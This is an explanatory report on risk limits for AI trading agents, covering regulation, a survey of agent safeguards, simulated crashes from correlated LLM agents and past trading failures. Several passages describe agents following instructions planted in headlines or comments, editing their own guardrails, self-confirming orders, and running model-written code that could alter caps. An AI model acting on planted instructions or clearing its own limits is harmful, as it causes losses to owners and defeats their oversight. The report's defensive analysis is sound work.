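The rules most clearly cover a customer's own agent when the customer has direct electronic access, which means sending orders to a market under the trading code of a firm (the provider). Every such order must pass through the provider's pre-trade controls, even if the customer has its own, and only the provider may change the settings of those controls. If customers use third-party trading software, the provider must ensure that the software includes equivalent controls.

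The rules are less clear for an agent connected to an ordinary retail account. The regulation puts no duties on a private customer, and whether the connection counts as direct electronic access depends on the definition in another EU law, Directive 2014/65/EU. Even if it doesn't count, a broker that uses algorithms to execute customers' orders must apply pre-trade controls to the orders it sends.

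### What regulators have said about agents

FINRA published its 2026 oversight report on 9 December 2025, five months before Robinhood opened accounts to agents. In its summary, *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), the law firm Debevoise notes that FINRA discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time. One risk is that an agent acts beyond what its user intended, according to Deschamps Marquis in *FINRA’s 2026 report addresses emerging trends and current practices*. Another is that people may be unable to audit what an agent did.

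According to the consultancy iason, FINRA suggests restrictions on access, tracking of the agent's actions, and defined guardrails. A hard limit would be one kind of guardrail. But FINRA only advises firms to consider whether they need such controls, and its advice is for firms exploring agents for their own use. Debevoise describes FINRA's report as restating existing rules, and a broker whose customers bring their own agents gets little else from it.

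Later official statements have focused more on the market than on individual accounts. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites two, neither of which requires anyone to install a limit. In mid-2026, the Bank of England publicly warned that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. In a June 2026 letter, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC's chair 13 questions, on topics including herding by agents at registered brokers.

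Banks are also deciding how to limit the agents they run themselves. Late-2026 press reports describe banks capping how long an agent may run and how much work it may take on. These caps limit losses only when combined with others, such as a cap on spending per order. An agent that may run for 30 minutes, send two orders a minute and spend $500 on each can spend $30,000 before it stops. Without the $500 cap, its first order alone could spend that much.

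These banks may not be typical. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites a survey by Wolters Kluwer, an information company, in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures. The survey question covered AI models in general, so the result doesn't show how many of the surveyed banks run agents that can move money.

### What options agents enforce

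*Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, completed in October 2026, provides the broadest evidence on agents that trade. Its six searches of GitHub, a site where developers publish code, found 765 projects. A keyword filter reduced these to 468, and reading those narrowed them to 215 in which a language model makes, proposes or blocks decisions about options.

The 215 projects are very new, and 129 of them appeared in the two weeks around one hackathon that required every entry to trade options. Most are probably not in serious use, since 161 have no stars, GitHub's equivalent of a like.

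The researchers scored 26 systems in detail. These include every broker interface, every academic system and every open-source project with at least 20 stars that they found. They chose another nine less popular projects to cover a range of designs.

For each safeguard, a system could receive one of three scores:

- *Full:* something outside the model enforces the safeguard, such as code, a configuration setting or the broker's policy.
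- *Partial:* the safeguard depends on the model following an instruction, is optional or off by default, or is something the agent can clear itself.
- *None:* the public documents don't mention it.

A system with a partial score may offer very little protection. OpenProphet stores all its guardrails in one place, which the agent can overwrite with a single call. schwab-mcp connects models to accounts at the broker Charles Schwab. A person approves each order through a chat service unless the operator starts the program with the "jesus-take-the-wheel" option.

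| Group | Systems scored | Can place orders | Full score for a pre-trade limit | Can reach unbounded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker interfaces | 8 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Open source, at least 20 stars | 7 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Open source, hand-picked | 9 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Academic | 2 | 0 | Not applicable | 0 |
| All | 26 | 22 | 10 | 13 |

The total of 10 out of 22 overstates how common such limits are, because six of the ten systems are in the hand-picked group. Excluding that group lowers the share of systems with a full score from 45% to 27% (4 of 15). It also raises the share with unbounded loss from 50% (13 of 26) to 65% (11 of 17).

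Kill switches are rarer than pre-trade limits. Five of the 22 systems enforce monitoring with a kill switch, and only one of those five, Robinhood's, is a broker interface.

### What counts as a pre-trade limit

A system can earn a full score for a pre-trade limit by requiring a person's approval instead of capping the amount of money. Interactive Brokers, TradeStation and Vida, a small crypto-options project, apparently earned theirs this way. At most seven of the 22 systems therefore have a fixed rule that code enforces on every order.

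The score for tastytrade is also doubtful. The only order check the study describes there is the confirmation code that the agent can use itself. Under the study's rules, that check should earn only a partial score.

One of the study's main arguments is that size caps don't stop dangerous options orders. As evidence, it reports that 4 of the 13 systems that can reach unbounded loss enforce a size cap. But for all four (tastytrade, Interactive Brokers, TradeStation and Vida), the evidence given describes a confirmation step and no size cap, so they don't illustrate the argument. The argument is still right, since a cap of one contract allows the sale of an uncovered call, which carries unbounded loss.

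The scores for the eight broker interfaces show why the count is a poor guide to safety:

| Interface | A person approves each order | Uncovered selling | Score for a pre-trade limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | No | Refused | Partial |
| Robinhood | Optional | Not offered | Partial |
| Interactive Brokers | Always | If the account allows it | Full |
| TradeStation | Always | If the account allows it | Full |
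| tastytrade | No, the agent can confirm | If the account allows it | Full |
| OKX | No | Possible | None |
| Public | No | Possible | None |
| Webull | No | Possible | None |

Of the eight brokers, only Alpaca and Robinhood bar every customer from selling uncovered options, though both have only partial scores. An owner who fears an unlimited loss is better protected at these two than at a broker with a full score, where one careless approval could let an uncovered call through. By the study's calculation, a separate approval level for agents that excludes uncovered selling would remove the risk of unlimited loss at the other six without changing any agent's code.

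A broker with a score of none may still check orders. Public and Webull offer US securities, so the checks under Rule 15c3-5 should still apply somewhere on the order's path. The researchers read the documents and code for the agent interfaces but couldn't see what runs on a broker's internal systems. They counted undocumented safeguards as missing and documented ones as present, even if somebody had switched them off.

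The figures for unbounded loss also assume the most permissive operator settings and the broker's highest options level. A customer without approval to sell uncovered options can't incur that loss. The researchers found no public report of a real loss caused by an autonomous options agent.

The scores may contain errors. One person scored the first systems, and a language model helped score the 13 that the researchers added later. The most important scores for those 13 were then rechecked, also with a model's help. Nobody measured how often two people would give the same score, so the totals could shift by a few systems, particularly where the choice was between a full and a partial score.

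### Robinhood's separate accounts

Robinhood keeps an agent's trading in a dedicated account with spending limits. The agent can't borrow on margin or sell uncovered options.

Keeping the agent's account separate from the customer's main account caps how much the agent can lose. Suppose a customer has $50,000 at the broker and moves $1,000 into the agent's account. If the agent only buys shares and options, it can't lose more than the $1,000, any later deposits and any gains it has made. This holds only if the agent can't draw on the main account, which is why *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* recommends that brokers never allow it.

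Robinhood's support article and its description of the order tool differ on which options orders an agent may place. The article describes only buying options. The tool description also includes selling calls against shares, selling puts backed by cash, and trading spreads, depending on the customer's approval level.

The difference hardly affects the maximum loss on a cash-backed put. An account with $1,000 can back one put with a $10 strike, and the loss stays below $1,000 even if the shares become worthless. But the difference matters for spreads, because assignment on a single put with a $100 strike could require the account to buy $10,000 of shares. Unless the broker steps in first, the loss could then exceed what the customer deposited.

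The reliability of approval levels depends on how carefully brokers assign them. In 2021, FINRA took action against Robinhood after finding that the firm used "option account approval bots" with limited human oversight. An owner who wants to limit an agent to simple trades can choose a low level instead of relying on the broker to refuse a high one.

### Who bears the loss

Neither Rule 15c3-5 nor Regulation 2017/589 requires a broker to repay a customer for a losing trade that passed the broker's checks. The EU regulation does hold a provider of direct electronic access responsible for what clients do under its trading code, but that responsibility covers compliance with market rules, not refunds to clients.

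In an ordinary brokerage account, gains and losses belong to the customer. If a position loses more than the account holds, the customer generally owes the broker the difference, as happened to clients of the natural-gas options fund in 2018. The broker bears the loss only if the customer can't pay, and Rule 15c3-5 requires the broker to limit that exposure.

A dispute is most likely when an agent follows instructions planted in text it reads. The owner never wanted the trade, but the order came through a connection the owner had authorised, so the broker may treat it as valid. Who pays then depends on the customer agreement and the general law. Before connecting an agent, an owner should check whether the agreement treats every order from it as the customer's own. A cap set in advance reduces the loss, whichever side bears it.

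### What academic designs contain

Developers who build their own agents often start from published research. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, dated September 2026, reviews 15 academic designs for trading agents. Seven have officially released code, and none of those seven enforces a stop-loss, position cap or drawdown limit outside the model.

The missing limits do little harm by themselves, because none of the releases can send an order to a broker. The releases only produce recommendations or run simulations on past prices. The danger is that somebody connects one to a real account and assumes that the code includes the risk controls described in the paper. TradingAgents, the most widely used of the designs, has over 100,000 stars on GitHub, so some users have probably done this.

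The closest thing to a stop-loss in TradingAgents is a field that the model fills in when it writes its report. FinAgent contains a strategy with a stop-loss, but the program never runs it. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the released code has neither.

Speed is another reason to add a limit in ordinary code. TradingAgents took over four minutes to reach a decision in its fastest configuration. A stop that waits for the model's next decision would therefore come at least four minutes late, while ordinary code can compare two numbers in a fraction of a second.

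Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model, audited the code of each release three times. Its runs agreed on 56 of 63 ratings, and a separate reading of the code settled the other seven. A text search, done without the model, confirmed that no release submits orders. The finding about missing limits is more reliable than the finer ratings, because it is easier to check whether a stop-loss exists than whether a design deserves partial credit for one.

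A developer who adds a cap to one of these releases may also have to isolate the code the model writes from both the cap and the broker's key. By default, ContestTrade extracts Python code from the model's reply and runs it on the operator's computer without isolating it. A planted headline could lead the model to write code that edits the cap, or that reads the key and sends an order that skips the check.

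## What happens when many agents trade under the same limits?

A pre-trade check compares an order with one owner's limits, so it can't detect that hundreds of other agents are sending the same order. Suppose 400 agents each hold 300 shares of the same company, priced at $100 each, and each owner caps orders at $30,000. An order to sell all 300 shares passes every check. If all 400 agents send it within four minutes, they sell 120,000 shares worth $12 million. In a thinly traded stock, selling that much can push the price down sharply without any agent breaking a limit.

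*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) expresses this as a sum. If agent i orders qᵢ shares, with sales counted as negative, and has a market weight wᵢ, the price responds to

Q = Σ wᵢqᵢ

The danger depends on how alike the agents are. When half of them buy and half sell, their orders roughly cancel out, but when they all react to the same news in the same way, Q grows with every agent that joins. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly warns that a market mechanism that copes with random traders may not cope with correlated ones.

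### Do agents trade alike?

In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 agents $100,000 each in simulated money and let them trade at live prices for seven days in October 2026. The agents ran on four families of models and worked in groups of ten. Some groups could read each other's posts or notes, and others were isolated.

Even the isolated agents made similar choices. All ten that ran on Claude Opus 5.5 bought the chipmaker TSM, five of them at the same price in the same second. A trade counted as in step if another agent in the same group traded the same stock in the same direction within 30 minutes. Excluding trades in a broad index fund, 36% to 57% of trades were in step in isolated groups, compared with 50% to 88% in groups that communicated. For sales alone, the ranges were 14% to 53% and 40% to 91%. The study had no human traders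 for comparison, so it doesn't show whether agents are more alike than people with the same instructions would be.

Part of the similarity may come from training. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.70 between the errors of agents that run on the same model. It traces much of this correlation to preference optimisation, a training stage that steers a model towards preferred answers. In one family of models, adding that stage raised the correlation by 0.24 to 0.28.

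Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, show why adding more agents doesn't average such errors away. If each agent's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two agents' errors is ρ, the variance of the average error of N agents is

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second stays the same. With ρ = 0.70, the average error of ten agents has a variance of 0.73σ², about the same as for 1.4 independent agents.

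Ross and colleagues then measured how seven models traded in 64 scenarios. After removing each model's response to the gap between price and value, they estimated that about half the variance would remain no matter how many models traded together. Pairs of more capable models traded more alike, but coming from the same company made no clear difference. The capability result is less certain than its statistics suggest, because the 21 pairs came from only seven models and so weren't independent.

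### A simulated market with hundreds of agents

Fayaz and colleagues' simulated orders couldn't move real prices. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tested what similar orders might do to a price. It measured the decisions of three models, then built a simulated market of agents that decide the same way. The experiment is part of FARSIGHT, the study's framework for rating trading agents.

Each model received 108 market snapshots, three times each. In every snapshot, the model held 300 shares and had to buy, sell or hold. The snapshots covered every combination of nine recent price changes from −6% to +6%, three stocks, two positions (just bought, or already down 3%), and whether a headline appeared. The headline was an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

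| Model | Sold after the headline | Behaviour without the headline |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 77% | Never traded |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 100% | Sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if already losing |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 100% | Bought in up to 67% of cases after a fall if just bought, sold in up to 33% if already losing |

When the models sold after the headline, they sold all or nearly all of their shares. They also sold everything in a replay of the fake press release that cut $2.2 billion from the value of the company Emulex in 2000. But Luna usually held after a false 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account, because the item needed confirmation. Gemini seemed to have memorised that hoax, since it sold in 28% of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama but in 96% when the tweet said "the President" instead.

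The simulated market trades one share with a true value of $100 for an hour. Each second, the price changes by

λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

The price impact λ starts at $0.0004 per share, so a sale of 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents. λ can rise fivefold when prices are volatile, to imitate how liquidity falls in a crash. Other traders, called value traders, buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above. They trade 80 shares a second for each dollar of difference.

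These numbers allow a rough prediction of how far the price will fall. The price settles when value traders buy as fast as others sell, so steady sales of s shares a second lower it by about s/80 dollars. Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes means selling 200 a second, which lowers the price by about $2.50. If 400 agents together sell the same number of shares in four minutes, they sell 500 a second, and the predicted fall is $6.25. The simulated fall was larger, about $9.60, probably because the orders arrive in uneven bursts and the market becomes less liquid as they arrive.

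Each agent decides once every four minutes, about as often as TradingAgents can, and the agents' decision times are staggered. An agent trades with the probabilities measured for its model and sells its whole position in one order. The experiment ran each setting 50 times with each of three shocks:

- *Fake headline.* The SEC report reaches about 93% of the agents. Without agents, the price falls only 0.1%.
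- *Sell program.* An outside trader sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which alone lowers the price by 2.6%.
- *Outside crash.* An outside trader sells 220,000 shares over five minutes. This alone lowers the price by 9.2%, about as much as the US flash crash of May 2010.

The study tested three controls. The first combines a cap of 300 shares per position with a loss halt at 3% of a full position, or about $900. The second freezes all the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price falls unusually far within one minute. The third, a source check, lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.

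### What the controls changed

The table shows the deepest fall with 400 agents, averaged over the runs. It leaves out Luna for the two price shocks, because Luna's agents don't trade on price changes alone.

| Control | Fake headline, all models | Sell program, DeepSeek | Sell program, Gemini | Outside crash, DeepSeek | Outside crash, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
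| None | 9.5–9.6% | 6.7% | 4.6% | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| Cap and loss halt | 3.6% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 4.6% | 17.3% | 10.8% |

Without controls, the agents turned a false headline into a large fall in the share price. After the headline, the owners of 400 agents ended up 5.2% worse off than if they had held their shares, a loss of about $1,560 each. An attacker who had sold the stock short beforehand could have profited without breaking into any of the agents.

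The loss halt works less well after the headline than in the outside crash. The headline makes agents sell before they have lost anything, and the halt takes effect only once the price is down about 3%. By then, the agents that decided first have already sold. With only the cap and loss halt, 6% of headline runs still had a flash crash, which the study defines as a price fall of at least 5%. In the outside crash, DeepSeek's agents sell mainly because they are already losing money, so the halt stops them in time. The freeze reacts to the first sharp drop and works against all three shocks.

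The 300-share cap contributed almost nothing to the fall. Doubling it changed the deepest fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. The cap equals each agent's starting position, so it blocks purchases but not sales. A position cap can keep an account from buying too much, but it can't stop many agents from selling what they already hold.

This conflicts with the rule that an agent should always be allowed to reduce its own risk. In the simulation, the sales that cause the crash all reduce the seller's position, so exempting them would defeat both the halt and the freeze. Spreading sales out is a partial compromise. With 200 agents, the headline caused crashes in 87% to 93% of runs when each agent sold in a single order, and in none when each split its sale into four orders over four minutes. With 400 or more agents, every run crashed even with split orders.

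A control also has to cover most of the agents. When the source check failed for half of the 400 agents, 88% of headline runs crashed. A freeze that only some brokers adopted would probably have the same problem, since 200 DeepSeek agents without any control crashed this market in 92% of runs. A broker is better placed than an individual owner to apply a freeze because it can cover all its agent accounts at once.

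### Halt the agent or sell its position?

Changing the loss halt into a stop-loss order with the same 3% threshold made the market far worse, with the price falling by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The remaining 50 were probably those that combined the sell program with Luna's agents, where the price normally falls by less than 3%, too little to trigger the stops.

The collapse happens because each forced sale pushes the price towards other agents' triggers. In the extreme case, all 400 stops trigger in the same second at $97. The agents then sell 120,000 shares before the value traders can react, and the price drops by $48 (120,000 × $0.0004). Thinner liquidity would make the drop larger. The freeze didn't help because stop-loss sales bypassed it, and the outside crash led to a collapse in all 150 runs.

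Xia and colleagues also list simultaneous stop-losses as a plausible source of volatility. The effect is more severe when the triggers are closer together. Agents that bought at different prices would normally have different triggers, but agents that share information may converge on similar ones. In one group that Fayaz and colleagues studied, all ten agents moved their stops for TSM to between $438 and $442, and eight chose exactly $440. The group also reduced the risk by agreeing to stagger some selling prices so that its members wouldn't all sell at once. Across the communicating groups, only 37 of 314 in-step sales came from stop orders, so most were fresh decisions that a halt or freeze could have blocked.

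*FinRL-DeepSeek Risk-First Architecture Structural Constraints for LLM-Driven Trading Agents* (2026), a preprint from May, takes the opposite approach, using a circuit breaker that forces the agent to sell its assets. It builds on Benhenda's *FinRL-DeepSeek* (2025), which trains a trading program by trial and error and feeds it risk assessments and recommendations that a language model draws from financial news. The Risk-First version adds the circuit breaker, a filter for unreliable model outputs and a training penalty for dangerous exposure.

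In a test on Nasdaq data, these three additions together reduced the largest fall in the portfolio's value from 58.37% to 56.09% and raised returns. That is a small reduction for a design meant to limit losses, and the result doesn't show the effect of the forced sale alone.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different situations. In a test on past prices, one portfolio's sale can't change what the market did next. A real account selling $30,000 of a heavily traded stock would also have almost no effect on the market, so selling early may be its best choice. But if every owner installs the same forced-sale rule, each may have to sell at a price the others have already pushed down.

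One objection to a halt is that it traps owners when bad news is true, so the simulation tested a drop of 8% in the share's real value. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their owners ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had kept their shares. With the halt and freeze, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value, so owners still bore the 8% loss, but the agents' selling didn't add to it.

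That test involved a single fall to a new level. If a company's value keeps falling for weeks, an owner may regret a halt that nobody reviews. A halt also can't prevent the liquidation of a leveraged account, so keeping leverage low protects other traders as well as the account's owner.

### Why the exchange's pause didn't start

US exchanges already pause trading in a stock after extreme price moves. The experiment included a version of their rule, called Limit Up-Limit Down. Trades can't happen more than 5% away from the average price of the previous five minutes, and trading stops for five minutes if the price stays at that boundary for 15 seconds.

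This pause never started in the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, long enough for the average to fall along with the price. Suppose the price stays at $100 for one minute, then falls steadily to $92 over the next four. The five-minute average is then $96.80 and the lower boundary, 5% below it, is $91.96, so the 8% fall stays just inside the boundary.

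Even without a pause, the boundary reduced the price drop caused by 400 DeepSeek agents from 9.6% to 8.2%. In the faster outside crash, trading paused about twice per run. The pauses reduced the deepest fall from 17.3% to 12.9%, still well above the 9.2% fall in a market without agents. An exchange pause can therefore make a crash less severe, but an agent's owner shouldn't rely on it to stop one.

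### Halts when nothing is wrong

The freeze prevents crashes by triggering early, so it also triggers on harmless price moves. Its threshold is three standard deviations of the price change in a calm minute. Random noise of about one cent a second gives that change a standard deviation of at most 8 cents, so the threshold is at most about 23 cents. Two agents that each sell 300 shares at almost the same time can lower the price by 24 cents and trigger the freeze.

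In an hour with no shock, the freeze stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times, because Gemini agents trade more often on small price changes. Each freeze lasts ten minutes, so the Gemini agents were frozen for about 24 minutes of the hour. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations reduced the average to 0.2 freezes for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. With the loss halt also in place, the deepest fall after each shock still stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents.

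A few ten-minute delays hardly matter to an owner who trades once a day, but they matter much more to an agent that has to respond to short-lived prices or sell one holding to meet a payment. The owner can choose a higher threshold to have fewer delays, but the fall before the freeze starts would be slightly deeper.

### How much depends on the simulation's assumptions?

Except in the test with true news, the simulated market's one asset has a constant true value, so panic selling is always a mistake and the price tends to recover. Real traders don't know the true value, and those who usually buy after a fall may stop buying when they are unsure why it happened. The agents are also simple, since they all hold the same share and their behaviour in each market state comes from only nine answers per model. Resampling those answers made little difference to the outside crash with 400 DeepSeek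 agents, but it changed the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the sell program into a crash, from 0% to 100%.

The number of agents needed for a crash depends on the chosen depth of the market. Doubling the value traders prevented all headline crashes with 200 agents, but not with 400. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* notes that 1,500 is about 1% of the agent accounts at Robinhood. But those customers would each have to hold about $30,000 of the same stock and use agents that react alike, so the 1% figure probably makes the danger sound closer than it is.

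Whether the market crashes also depends on when agents decide. If each agent has its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, the share of headline runs that crash falls from 100% to 13% with 400 agents, but it is 97% with 600. The 30-minute window that Fayaz and colleagues used is too wide to show whether real agents would sell close enough together to cause a crash. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, the outside crash deepened to 35.9%, and the halt and freeze together brought it back to 9.2%.

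Using different models helps only partly. With an equal mix of the three models, 400 agents still crashed the market in every headline run, but the outside crash reached 12.8% instead of DeepSeek's 17.3%. Giving agents five different investor profiles reduced headline crashes to 4% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents, but every run with 400 agents still crashed. The profiles also created a new problem for Luna, whose agents had ignored falling prices until some were given the profile of a momentum trader, who sells when prices fall.

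Correlated agents don't always destabilise a market. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which agents received a reasonably accurate estimate of a share's value. As agents replaced random traders, the price stayed closer to the true value, because the agents bought when the price was too low and sold when it was too high.

The effect reversed when every agent also read eight comments claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. With only language-model agents trading, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. The comments also included instructions to trade on the lower figure, so the result partly reflects how readily models follow instructions in what they read. Together with the fake-headline results, this suggests that similar agents steady a price when the information they share is good and disrupt it when that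 information is bad. The simulation didn't test any limits, but a cap on each account can't improve the information agents share.

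## How do limits fail, and what harm fits inside them?

A limit bounds an account's loss only if every order goes through the check, the agent can't change the rule, the account data is accurate, and the limited quantity determines the loss. Each of these conditions has failed in a documented case. Two of the largest failures happened at firms that had many limits and used no language model, but their causes apply equally to an agent's orders.

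### Knight Capital's router

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a US broker lost over $460 million from 45 minutes of trading on 1 August 2012. Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. New router software was supposed to replace old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, but a technician copied the new software to only seven of the eight servers. On the eighth, a setting meant for the new software switched the old code back on.

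The old code originally counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete. Knight moved that count to another part of the program in 2005 and never retested the old code. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, leaving Knight long $3.5 billion in some and short $3.15 billion in others.

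Knight did check for erroneous orders, but mainly before they reached the router. No control compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. For a customer order of Q shares, such a control could allow a new order of n shares only if

F + O + n ≤ Q

where F is the number of shares already traded and O is the number in open orders. The same problem can arise with an agent if a program splits the model's orders or resends those that time out. A check on the model's request sees a single order for 300 shares, however many orders the program then sends. The check therefore has to run after the last program that can create or repeat an order.

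A cap on order size would hardly have helped Knight, because its average trade was only about 100 shares. A cap on net exposure would have counted only $350 million of the $6.65 billion in gross exposure, because the long and short positions largely offset each other. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a gross limit of $2 million, which they passed in about a second at that morning's average pace. But Knight hadn't connected this limit to the software that sent orders, so passing it didn't stop the orders.

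Knight relied on people to watch its positions. The monitoring program sent no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. A separate system had sent staff 97 emails about the faulty code before the market opened, but they didn't act on them. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there too. The SEC concluded that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. For an agent's owner, the equivalent is to use the kill switch before looking for the cause.

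Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the market access rule, according to the SEC's announcement.

Webull's agent interface is a smaller example of an unchecked path. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* reports that the interface's advertised caps are never applied to options orders. Someone reading the code could easily find the caps and assume they apply to every order.

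A developer can prevent this by putting the check inside the one function that sends orders to the broker, so that orders for shares, options and crypto all have to pass it. If each type of order has its own validation function, developers have to remember to call the check in every new one. The study also recommends concentrating reviews on shared order tools, because a missing check there affects every agent that uses them.

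### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK regulator of financial conduct, traces what happened to it:

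| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits in the order system blocked them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them because of closed markets or missing data | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended them after they had started | 242 | $163 billion |
| They stayed active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The controls stopped most of the basket. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes, about 0.3% of the mistaken total, and lost $48 million. The trading algorithm, though not a safety control, also helped. It was spreading the sales over the day, which gave the trader time to notice that the firm's exposure looked wrong. An index of European shares still fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

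Most of the limits that the basket broke only triggered warnings. The system showed 711 alerts in one window, with 18 visible at a time. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*, issued with the regulator that supervises UK banks, counts 65 fixed-limit alerts among them. A single click overrode all the others, and the notice says that traders could click through the warnings "with ease".

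Unlike the trader, a trading agent might read all 711 warnings. But if the agent can override a warning, it can do so by mistake or because an attacker told it to, so the warning isn't a hard limit. In *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, seven of the 26 systems have a similarly weak check before an order goes out, because the agent can pass it on its own or it can be switched off in the settings.

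The fixed limits covered the wrong quantity. They blocked any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, but not a basket that was too large in total. With 349 orders, the first limit allowed a basket of up to

349 × $2 billion = $698 billion

which is more than the mistaken basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used a fixed limit on the basket's total since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident. The FCA found that the same limit in London would have cancelled every order.

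Another limit had become too loose. The trading system suspended an order if the share's price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the pandemic turbulence of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident. At 15%, the system suspended only eight orders. A threshold raised for a crisis should return to its old value automatically unless someone renews it.

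Within two weeks, Citigroup had added the $4 billion limit in London, lowered the limit per order from $2 billion to $250 million, and restored the 5% threshold. These changes would have stopped the $444 billion basket. The $4 billion limit alone would still allow a $58 million basket entered at 50 times its intended size, or $2.9 billion. A large trading desk may need a limit that high, but the owner of an agent that usually trades $1,000 a day can set one much closer to normal use.

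### An agent with a false view of its account

The first two failures involved faulty checks on true data. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an agent receives false data about its own positions. They gave agents $5,000 each in simulated money and replayed a month of prices for about 100 large US technology and other Nasdaq stocks. One agent chose its own tools and actions, while the other followed fixed steps of analysis, decision and execution. In each test, the researchers changed only one part of the system.

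The account state was falsified by altering the function that reported the agent's holdings. The fixed-step agent always saw shares in a particular company among its holdings, even after it had sold them. It kept selling, and because the simulation allowed short sales, its short position grew while the market rose.

| Fixed-step agent | True holdings reported | False holdings reported |
|---|---|---|
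| Return over the month | +0.91% | −61.02% |
| Average share of capital in positions | 20.78% | 646.86% |
| Largest fall from a peak | 1.59% | 91.97% |

A rule against short sales fails if it relies on a false report of the agent's holdings. Suppose the agent starts with 100 shares and the report still shows 100 after every sale. Each order to sell 100 appears to leave zero, so the code allows it. After ten such sales, the account is short 900 shares.

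In the experiment, a separate log of executed trades stayed correct throughout, and code that calculated positions from that log would have refused the second sale. Code can also compare the log with the position report after each trade. After the first sale, the log shows zero shares and the report still shows 100, so the code halts the agent until someone explains the difference. The code should wait a few seconds before halting the agent, because a new trade can take a moment to appear in a report.

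A real account would probably have lost less. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* notes that US rules limit initial leverage on shares to 2:1. A broker that uses its own records to check this limit should refuse new short sales well before positions reach 6.5 times the capital. The test also covered only one month and left out fees and slippage. It shows how a false report can produce an extreme position, but not how often this happens or how large a typical loss would be.

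The agent that chose its own tools received the opposite false report, which always showed that it held none of a particular stock. It kept buying that stock, and its largest position rose from 39% of the account to 63%. Because prices were rising, its return also rose, from 7.81% to 9.83%. An owner who looked only at profit would have thought the agent was doing better.

False prices can also defeat a check. In another test, Yan and colleagues fed this agent prices of $200 for Microsoft and $100 for Apple, about 60% below their previous levels. The agent spent $1,900, or 78% of its cash, on five Microsoft shares and nine Apple shares. At the earlier prices, those shares would have cost about $4,800, roughly twice the cash the agent had. A check on available cash would have allowed the order if it used the same price feed.

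### Losses that break no rule

Suppose an agent trades $10,000 a day and loses 0.5% of that amount through poor prices and fees. It loses $50 a day. Over the 252 trading days in a year, this adds up to

252 × $50 = $12,600

An agent can lose almost a third of a $40,000 account without triggering a $500 daily loss halt, while each order stays well within the caps on size, exposure and price.

Adding up the losses over a longer period can catch this. The table assumes that the account loses exactly $50 each day and that nothing else changes its value.

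| Limit | When it stops the agent | Lost by then |
|---|---|---|
| $500 in one day | Never | $12,600 in a year |
| $200 in any 5 trading days | Day 4 | $200 |
| $500 in any 21 trading days | Day 10 | $500 |
| 15% below the account's peak | Day 120 | $6,000 |

Real accounts also rise and fall with the market, which makes a small steady loss harder to detect. Suppose these market moves average zero and have a standard deviation of $200 a day. Over n days, the steady loss adds up to 50n dollars, while the standard deviation of the market moves is 200√n dollars. Over 21 days, the loss is $1,050 and the standard deviation is about $917. Even an agent that loses nothing to costs would exceed a $500 limit by chance in nearly three out of ten 21-day periods. Raising the limit to $1,500 avoids most of these false halts, but the steady loss alone would not reach it in 21 days.

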